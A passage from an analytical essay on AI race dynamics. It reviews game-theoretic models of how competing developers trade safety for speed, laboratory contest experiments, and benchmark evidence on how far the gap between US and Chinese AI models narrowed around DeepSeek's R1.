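In the models of effort, a player can lose no more than the prize and its spending. In a second group of models, developers can go faster by taking less care, for example by testing a system for less time before they use it, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone. A close race in these models therefore affects safety as well as spending.

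### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the simplest version of the contest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Going from complete safety to no precautions therefore raises a team's score as much as one extra unit of capability.

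Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake, the follower must set its safety level just over $\Delta$ below the leader's, so winning is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

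$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to try to overtake it. It therefore sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the lead is larger than $e$. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. At an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions.

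The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. The larger $\mu$ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on neglecting safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | $\mu$ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
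| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the rival is close, even if both are strong. Knowing both is therefore more dangerous than knowing only one's own in every row except the fourth, where enmity is low and skill counts for little.

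Adding teams also raises the danger when teams know everything or nothing about capabilities. A new Chinese competitor could therefore reduce safety among American companies even if it never took the lead.

### How decisive the race is

In this first model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states have capabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, choose safety levels $s_1$ and $s_2$, and perform at $k_i = x_i - s_i$. The first state's chance of winning is

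$$p_1 = \frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning at $m$ = 2 and a 98% chance at $m$ = 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

A little more care makes a win more likely to end well, but also makes winning less likely. State 1 balances the two where

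$$m\,p_2\,\big(s_1 - (1-e)\,s_2\big) = 1$$

and state 2 does the same with the numbers swapped. If the two know that they are level, each has an even chance and both choose the same safety level, so the condition reduces to $s = 2/(me)$, with a maximum of 1. More decisive races and more hostile rivals both mean less care.

Solving the two conditions for an enmity of 0.9 gives the chance of disaster at different gaps, when both states know both capabilities.

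| Capability gap | $m$ = 2 | $m$ = 5 | $m$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 52% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

In the two more decisive races, the danger rises steeply as the gap closes. At $m$ = 2, a tie carries no risk because giving up safety hardly improves the odds of winning. Wider gaps carry a small risk because the follower gives up a little safety to stay in contention. Near-parity is therefore dangerous only if small differences in performance decide who wins.

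Nobody can measure $m$ directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and when the people involved sound certain about how fast they will progress. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

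### What changes when a rival reveals its capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three levels of knowledge. In their model, states are never safer when they know their own capabilities than when they know none. Whether also knowing the rival's capabilities increases the risk depends on decisiveness ($m$). In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when $m$ is above about 6 and less risky below that.

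The answer varies because the news can have two opposite effects. In one example, two states with an enmity of 1 are in a fully decisive race, and the leader has a capability of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 while each state knows only its own capability. Both capabilities then become public.

| Follower's capability | Gap | Leader's safety before | Leader's safety after |
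|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A leader can take full safety precautions if it finds that its rival is far behind, but it gives up most of them if the rival is close.

R1 showed Americans that a rival was close behind, and its open release let them check this themselves. The contest model predicts that, in a decisive race between hostile rivals, both sides would then take less care over safety.

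Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 in similar terms. The American government knew of the Soviet programme but had underestimated it, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority until after the launch. An American test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This shows that a public surprise can speed up a leader, but the prediction also concerns safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues give no measure of American safety before and after Sputnik, and they concede that the space race was probably less risky than many other races.

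Another of the paper's examples fits less well. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that accurate information might have prevented this buildup. But the United States kept building quickly after it learned that it had a large lead. By 1961 it knew that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

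R1 also differed from the announcement in the model, because it showed only what DeepSeek was willing to release, whereas in the model both sides learn everything about each other. Its effect on the other two conditions is also unclear. A published recipe makes progress more predictable, which suggests a more decisive race. But it also makes copying easier and losing less harmful, which, like lower enmity, leads both sides to take more care.

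The model also fixes each state's budget, so more safety always means less speed. In the effort models, budgets grow as the gap between rivals closes. A company could therefore spend more on safety in total after R1, even if a smaller share of its money and time goes to safety.

### When the follower takes the bigger risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, finds that a race with a gap can be more dangerous than a close one. The models discussed so far found the opposite, at least when small differences matter. In the paper's model, players gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A player can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands well and can run more safely. Players who reach the highest of three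 knowledge levels can use the technology without risk.

A follower has no well-understood version of the technology to fall back on, so it can either use its best technology, which is dangerous, or wait and perhaps lose. Its choice depends on enmity and on how likely its inferior technology is to work.

- If enmity is only moderate, or the follower's technology has little chance of success, the follower waits. It starts taking risks only if it catches up, so the danger is greater at a tie.
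- If enmity is high and the follower's technology has a good chance, the follower gambles. Once it catches up it can use a weaker but safer version, so the danger falls.

Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one who is slightly behind may cut across the corner.

If China was such a follower, its catching up could have made the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model differs because each state makes one choice and cannot wait for safer technology. Stafford and colleagues let players wait, but their race can end at any moment, whether or not the players are level. They expect that if a race ended only when one side fell so far behind that it gave up, players would cut the most corners near that point.

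Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each attempt to use the most powerful version risks disaster. Both players hold back if that risk is above about 20%, but use the version at every stage if it is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

A careless follower can be dangerous even if it loses the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues assume in their model that the loser's tests can also cause disasters, both states take less care, because each controls only part of the shared danger.

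### When rivals hold back

If a disaster would ruin both sides, each has a selfish reason to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when that reason is strong enough to make them do so.

Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at the smaller rate $\beta$. Development costs nothing.

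Firms that pace stay level with the safety limit and run no risk, while firms that race grow faster but may lose everything. The next table uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples ($\alpha$ = 2, $\beta$ = 1, $g$ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and assumes the hazard is constant whenever a firm is above the limit. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within a year. The middle columns give each firm's expected profits as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

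| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, here 0.5, which is how much faster profits grow when both firms race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this boundary, racing is more profitable even when both firms could agree to slow down.

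The upper boundary, $(1-g)\alpha$ (here 1.0), is what a leader gains from its own extra speed when the follower will race regardless. Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. Above the upper boundary, the danger is great enough that the leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

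Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries. At $g$ = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then give up little growth by pacing. Patient firms are also more willing to pace if the danger grows as they go further beyond the limit.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. This adds no danger because risk depends only on the more advanced firm. The leader may wait for the follower, and the two then advance together at the pace of safety progress. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead. Doraszelski's model of accumulated knowledge also predicts that the follower speeds up while the leader eases off, so spending alone cannot show whether a leader has slowed down out of caution.

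#### Hidden progress and trust

Firms can develop models in secret, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between development and deployment during which the rival cannot see the new model. A firm that breaks the pacing arrangement can use the delay to build a lead, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. With the values in the table, pacing can survive a delay of about seven months at a hazard of 0.9, but only about one month at 0.6. Above the upper boundary, it can survive any delay.

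This differs from the earlier finding that knowledge of a rival is dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only shows them how much they could gain by cutting corners. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also punish a rival that breaks the arrangement, if they notice in time. R1 gave Americans a better idea of how close DeepSeek was in January 2025, but a single release doesn't let rivals watch what a company does next.

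Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger passes a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop, and when this trust is very low, racing until disaster is the only outcome. Finding out faster does not always help, since each firm may wait to see the other stop first.

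#### Sharing the technology

An open release could remove the reason to race. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, so these figures describe a scenario.

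If all three laboratories published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. DeepSeek's release fell far short of that level of openness because its American rivals kept most of their research private.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

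#### From firms to countries

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments also care about military power, and may accept more danger to keep it from an enemy. But a firm in the model ignores the harm a disaster does to everyone else, and a government would find that harm harder to ignore. The model also assumes both players know and agree on how large the danger is. Two governments that disagreed about the danger could behave quite differently, even if they were exactly level.

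### The two predictions on safety

5. Learning that rivals are close lowers spending on safety. The test is the share of money and time that developers give to safety, because total spending on it can rise as budgets grow. After January 2025, companies should have shortened their tests or relaxed their rules, and should have done so because of Chinese competition. The prediction depends on a decisive race and high enmity. Stafford and colleagues would expect the opposite of a hostile follower that had been gambling with inferior technology and then caught up.

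6. If both sides see a large enough shared danger, closeness need not produce a race. Pauses, slower releases or agreements between close rivals would support this, as long as fear of a disaster was the reason for them. Continued racing would be weaker evidence against it, since at intermediate levels of danger the rivals may race even though both would prefer to slow down. Restraint should also be more common where each side can see what the other is developing.

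## What laboratory races show

Economists test contest models by paying people to race each other, in a laboratory or online. The experimenter sets how far apart two players start and records exactly what each one spends. Outside the laboratory, a company in the lead usually also has more money and better chips than its rival, so nobody can tell how much of its spending comes from being in the lead.

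### Spending at different gaps

Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which the leader outspends the follower and both spend more as the gap closes. According to *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012), the first player to win ten rounds won the race, and each player had a limited budget. Luck also affected progress, so the bigger spender could lose a round.

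Players mostly did not adjust their investment to the gap as the model predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the follower was far behind, and the leader did not end up investing almost alone as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the finish, but investment rose with progress in general, a pattern that Zizzo could not explain.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results much closer to theory. They ran 470 races among 94 people in Montreal, using a version of the Fudenberg model in which a follower who is far enough behind gives up. In each round a player bought no points, one point for 0.2 tokens or two points for 0.8 tokens. If both players bought points, each received an extra one, to represent knowledge leaking between rivals. The first to reach 16 points won 20 tokens, worth five Canadian dollars. Some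 races started level and others with one player two or four points ahead, and everyone played both leader and follower.

Players who were level bought the most, leaders bought less, and followers bought the least. The next table compares the model's predictions with average purchases, which are calculated from how often players chose each option.

| Gap in points | Leader, predicted | Leader, actual | Follower, predicted | Follower, actual |
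|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | about 1.7 | 2 | about 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.70 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.47 | 0 | 0.78 |

Effort fell as the gap widened, but far more gradually than the model predicts. Under the model, a follower two points behind should quit, yet followers in that position bought the maximum 61% of the time. The share of followers who bought nothing exceeded half only at a gap of four points. Some of this persistence came from inexperience, since players moved closer to the predictions in the second half of each session.

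The leader spent about as much with a two-point lead as when level, so most of the extra effort when the race was close came from followers. If American companies already regarded China as a serious rival before R1, these results suggest that a narrower gap would have changed their spending only a little.

Close races were also wasteful. In the longer races, pairs that started level lost 27% of their potential joint earnings, compared with 14% for pairs that started four points apart.

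### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in at least three ways. Zizzo's races involved luck, so a follower could hope to catch up without outspending the leader, whereas a follower in Kassab and Xie's could catch up only if the leader eased off, because luck played no part. Zizzo also limited budgets, which could have held back any leader who had spent heavily to get ahead. Kassab and Xie's model predicts large, abrupt changes in effort, which are easier to detect than the gradual changes that Harris and Vickers predict.

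Mago and colleagues' own experiment helps separate the effect of luck from that of budgets. They had 108 students play best-of-three contests under Tullock's rule, in which a player's chance of winning a round equals their share of the total bids. Players could bid up to 100 francs in every round, far more than is optimal in theory, so budgets hardly constrained them. In one version, the only prize was 100 francs for the overall winner. The predictions below follow from the formulas in the paper.

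| Situation | Predicted bids | Average actual bids |
|---|---|---|
| One player has won the first round | Leader 14.1, follower 4.7 | Leader 37.0, follower 28.1 |
| Each player has won a round | 25.0 each | 33.2 and 31.7 |

Leaders outbid followers even though luck affected every round, so luck alone does not explain Zizzo's result. But how much luck affects the outcome still matters. In another version, Mago and colleagues made the outcome depend much more on luck and added a prize of 25 francs for each round. Theory then predicts that leaders and followers will bid equally, and on average leaders bid 24.4 and followers 23.3. AI companies also earn money from each successful model, which gives a follower a reason to keep spending even if it doubts it can win the whole race.

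The budget limit and the length of the races are therefore both plausible reasons for Zizzo's result. Mago and colleagues varied luck and prizes but not budgets or the number of rounds, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Large American companies can raise more money when they need it, so they are more like the players in Mago and colleagues' experiment. A Chinese laboratory with a fixed stock of chips is closer to a player with a limited budget.

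The table also casts doubt on how much closeness adds to total effort. The model predicted that combined bids would rise from 19 francs when one player was ahead to 50 when the players were level, but they averaged 65 in both cases. Pairs that reached a third round bid more in that round than they had earlier, so the flat average partly reflects which pairs got that far. The main reason, though, is that players who were behind bid six times as much as predicted.

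Overspending is common in contest experiments. People may enjoy winning, or care more about beating the other player than about how much money they make. Sheremeta, who reviewed the field in 2018, found that most predictions about direction still hold, including that unequal players try less hard. The experiments are therefore a better guide to whether effort rises or falls than to how much it changes.

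All these races end with a winner, whereas AI companies move on to the next model. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with no fixed end, several prizes and uncertain progress. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether the rivals keep competing or one takes a lasting lead and total research falls. In the experiment, players responded much less to those changes, and in most versions one player tended to become entrenched in the lead. Near-parity may therefore be temporary even when there is always another prize.

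### Safe and unsafe moves

In spending experiments, players who overspend lose only money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a choice between speed and safety. They recruited people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half steps. An unsafe move also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

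A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a player who made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time in both cases. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but these attitudes had no significant effect.

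The prize helps to explain why a higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe earn 59 units each. If one player makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected payoff to about 99 units. The rules thus reward a small lead very heavily, like the fully decisive race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if both players always play unsafe at that maximum risk, each can expect only about 7 units.

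After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a 10% maximum. Unsafe moves rose to 64%. The difference was significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regression. They ran the versions at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version. The main regression adjusts for nationality, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

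#### The opponent's last move

The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not set out to test for them. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.64, or 0.61 after adjusting for the player's own first move. For a player whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average, a coefficient of 0.61 multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%.

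This effect was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be generally less careful than others. The coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence that players copied each other is reasonable, but its strength depends on the method. Kassab and Xie similarly found that players invested more after rounds in which both had invested. They attributed this to the bonus point, but players may also have been responding to an active rival.

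#### Position in the race

The paper's title refers to a second finding, that players who fall behind take more risks. The regressions support this only in some situations, because the effect of position depends on what the players did in the previous round. The next table adds up the relevant coefficients for a player one step further ahead. A negative number means that a lead makes unsafe play less likely and falling behind makes it more likely.

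| Previous round | Main regression | Adjusted for first move | Registered regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Both unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.30 |

After two safe moves, the player behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one. After two unsafe moves, the player ahead was more likely to stay unsafe, perhaps to protect the lead the same way they had won it. Players chose the unsafe move 58% of the time overall, so two unsafe moves were probably the most common situation, and the result in that situation contradicts the paper's title.

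The effect after two safe moves is also fragile. It is significant at the 5% level only in the regression that adjusts for the first move (p = 0.048). The p-values in the other two regressions are 0.113 and 0.064. Without separate effects for each combination of moves, players who were ahead appear slightly more likely to play unsafe, but the difference is not significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of players who copy their opponent's last move, and it reproduced the broad pattern of unsafe play at the three levels of risk. But they chose the model's strategies after seeing the data, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

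The experiment only indirectly tests prediction 5, that learning that a rival is close lowers safety. Every pair started level and could always see both positions, so nobody received surprising news about a rival. The regressions compare being ahead with being behind, whereas the prediction compares a small gap with a large one. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it, while in most of the safety models a disaster harms everyone.

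An earlier experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie describe, has some bearing on prediction 6, that close rivals may hold back. Players could choose to do their research jointly or separately. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. The incentive to cooperate was saving money, so the experiment does not show whether fear of a shared disaster would keep rivals cooperating for longer.

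### From volunteers to companies and states

The evidence on spending is firmer than the evidence on position and safety because Kassab and Xie set the starting gaps and compared the same people as leaders and followers. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, all gaps came from the players' own moves. A player who prefers unsafe moves tends to get ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the effect of that preference.

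Even the firmer laboratory results come from races for a few dollars. Larger stakes could change how competitors respond to each other, as well as how much they spend. In Doraszelski's model, a larger prize can reverse a firm's response to a rival's progress. A government that thinks its security is at risk may also keep racing when it is so far behind that a volunteer in an experiment would give up.

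Kassab and Xie's players saw their rival's exact score before every move. AI companies have to infer a rival's progress from published models, test scores and rumours, and they may disagree about who is ahead. Managers, investors and regulators also influence a company's decisions. They may restrain the urge to win that leads volunteers to overspend, or they may share it.

The experiments by Kassab and Xie and by Fernández Domingos and Han do not test prediction 3, on cheaper progress, or prediction 4, on obstruction. Neither experiment made progress cheaper partway through a race or let players raise a rival's costs.

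## How far the gap narrowed and how far people thought it had

Companies and governments respond to the gap they believe exists, and in January 2025 beliefs changed much faster than the models did. The measured gap between the best American and the best Chinese models shrank greatly between 2023 and early 2025, mostly before DeepSeek released R1. Measurements since then conflict. User votes and one broad index show the American lead growing again in 2025, while other tests show Chinese models still catching up in 2026.

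### User votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns its users' votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the usual chess formula, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win this share of votes, with ties counting as half:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The figure for May 2023 comes from Fortune (2026). Those for January 2024 and the lower pair for February 2025 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The rest come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last column is calculated using the formula.

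| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in % | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | over 30 | about 85% or more |
| January 2024 | not given | not given | over 100 | 9.3 | about 64% or more |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.7 | 53% |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4 | 51% |
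| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7 | 56% |

The two editions differ on February 2025 partly because they have different American leaders. A Google model led in the 2025 edition, and OpenAI's o1 led in the 2026 edition, whose ratings correct for the style of the answers. In both, R1 was so close that voters would have split almost evenly between it and the leader. The 2026 edition also says that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the American models, although R1 is five points behind in its own ratings.

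The percentages are less precise than they look because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged but reduce the American lead in March 2026 from 2.7% to 1.6%. It is safer to compare leads in points or shares of votes.

The American lead grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". That is reasonable compared with the 300-point gap of 2023, but a reader could easily miss that China was closer a year earlier.

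Votes are also an imprecise measure of ability. People mostly vote on everyday requests, which several models can answer well, so a model that is much better at hard research problems may score only slightly higher. In a 2025 criticism that Stanford HAI summarises, Singh and colleagues add that developers can test several versions of a model on the site before one appears in the public ranking. Developers with more data from the site can also train for what its voters like. Both practices could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, depending on which country's companies use them more.

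### Test scores before R1

Benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong also show Chinese models catching up during 2024. Stanford HAI compared the best model from each country at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024.

| Benchmark | Subject | US lead, end of 2023 (points) | US lead, end of 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
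| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |

When these gaps closed, DeepSeek had not yet released R1, and its V3 model had been out for only a few days. Alibaba had released two generations of its Qwen models during the year.

Some of the narrowing comes from the limits of the tests, because once the leader approaches full marks on an easy benchmark, the follower can keep gaining while the leader has little room to improve. The gap closed least on MMMU, where the best American model, o1, scored 78.2% and still had room to improve. Stanford HAI also assumes that companies' self-reported scores are accurate. The table therefore overstates how completely the gap closed, but the fall from 24 points to under 2 in mathematics is too large for these problems alone to explain.

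### The lag in months

Once the leading models all score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to set a new record on this index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Epoch AI found Chinese models seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford HAI, by contrast, reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025 on Arena, where users vote for the model they prefer, which may be one that does worse on the tests.

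The next table compares leading American and Chinese models at four dates. R1's score comes from Epoch AI's December 2025 table, o1's from its later page on the pace of progress, and the others from its comparison of open and closed models, which runs to May 2026. Epoch AI occasionally re-estimates all scores, but the changes are small. The last column converts points into months at 14 points a year, the rate at which the record score has risen since September 2024.

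| Date | US model and score | Chinese model and score | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 3 | 3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8 | 7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 8 | 7 |

On the index, as on Arena, China was closer to the US at the time of R1 than a year later. Chinese scores hardly moved between the summer and December of 2025, while the American record rose by about four points. The evidence that the gap widened is moderate, because each score has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

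A lag in months is easier to grasp than one in index points, but its length depends on which model is used for comparison. When R1 came out, it scored higher than o1-mini, then four months old, but lower than o1, then one month old, so the lag could be put at one month or four. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5, then eight months old, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old.

The same problem affects comparisons of open-weight and closed models, which are relevant to China because the highest-scoring open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. It compares those 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An earlier Epoch AI page put the lag at three months and about 7 points. Someone who read only the headline figures could think that China was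 three, four or seven months behind, when the underlying scores differed much less.

According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that on cyber-security tasks, the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. This does not contradict the wider gap on Epoch AI's index, because Chinese models may have been catching up in hacking while falling behind in other work.

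In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also published an evaluation of DeepSeek's newest model. In an online discussion of it, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one participant took the result to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was weaker on questions its developers could not have seen. The same participant noted a less charitable reading, in which an American agency had found American models best on tests that only it could run. Keeping questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

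A constant lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long.

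### Three per cent fewer points or 14% more errors

The most dramatic figures for 2026 come from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports his 5 October estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3% on benchmark scores. He had put the gap at about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, accounted for most of the narrowing. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 83.4 for the best model from the American company Anthropic.

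The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of Anthropic's score. But if the scores are read as percentages of full marks, Anthropic's model lost 16.6 points and DeepSeek's lost 18.9:

$$\frac{100-81.1}{100-83.4} = \frac{18.9}{16.6} \approx 1.14$$

DeepSeek's model therefore made about 14% more errors. This figure and the 2.3-point gap are both correct, and which is more useful depends on how the model is used. A person who checks every answer may hardly notice 2.3 points, but a company that lets a model work unsupervised cares about errors because each mistake hurts it.

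Near the top of a scale, a small gap in scores can mean a large gap in errors. If one model scores 99 and another scores 96, the scores differ by only 3%, but the weaker model makes four times as many errors. The percentage gap in scores can therefore shrink because a test has become too easy. Here, though, the gap in errors also narrowed quickly. With Anthropic's score held at 83.4, a 15% gap in scores would mean the weaker model made about 75% more errors, and a 9% gap would mean about 45% more.

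Lea himself warned that such rankings shift. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The gap between each country's best models also does not show how many companies can produce one that good. The leading Chinese model can differ from one measure to the next. In March 2026, the best Chinese model on Arena was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, while DeepSeek's best was 79 points behind Anthropic's, about twice the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

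### Models that the public cannot use

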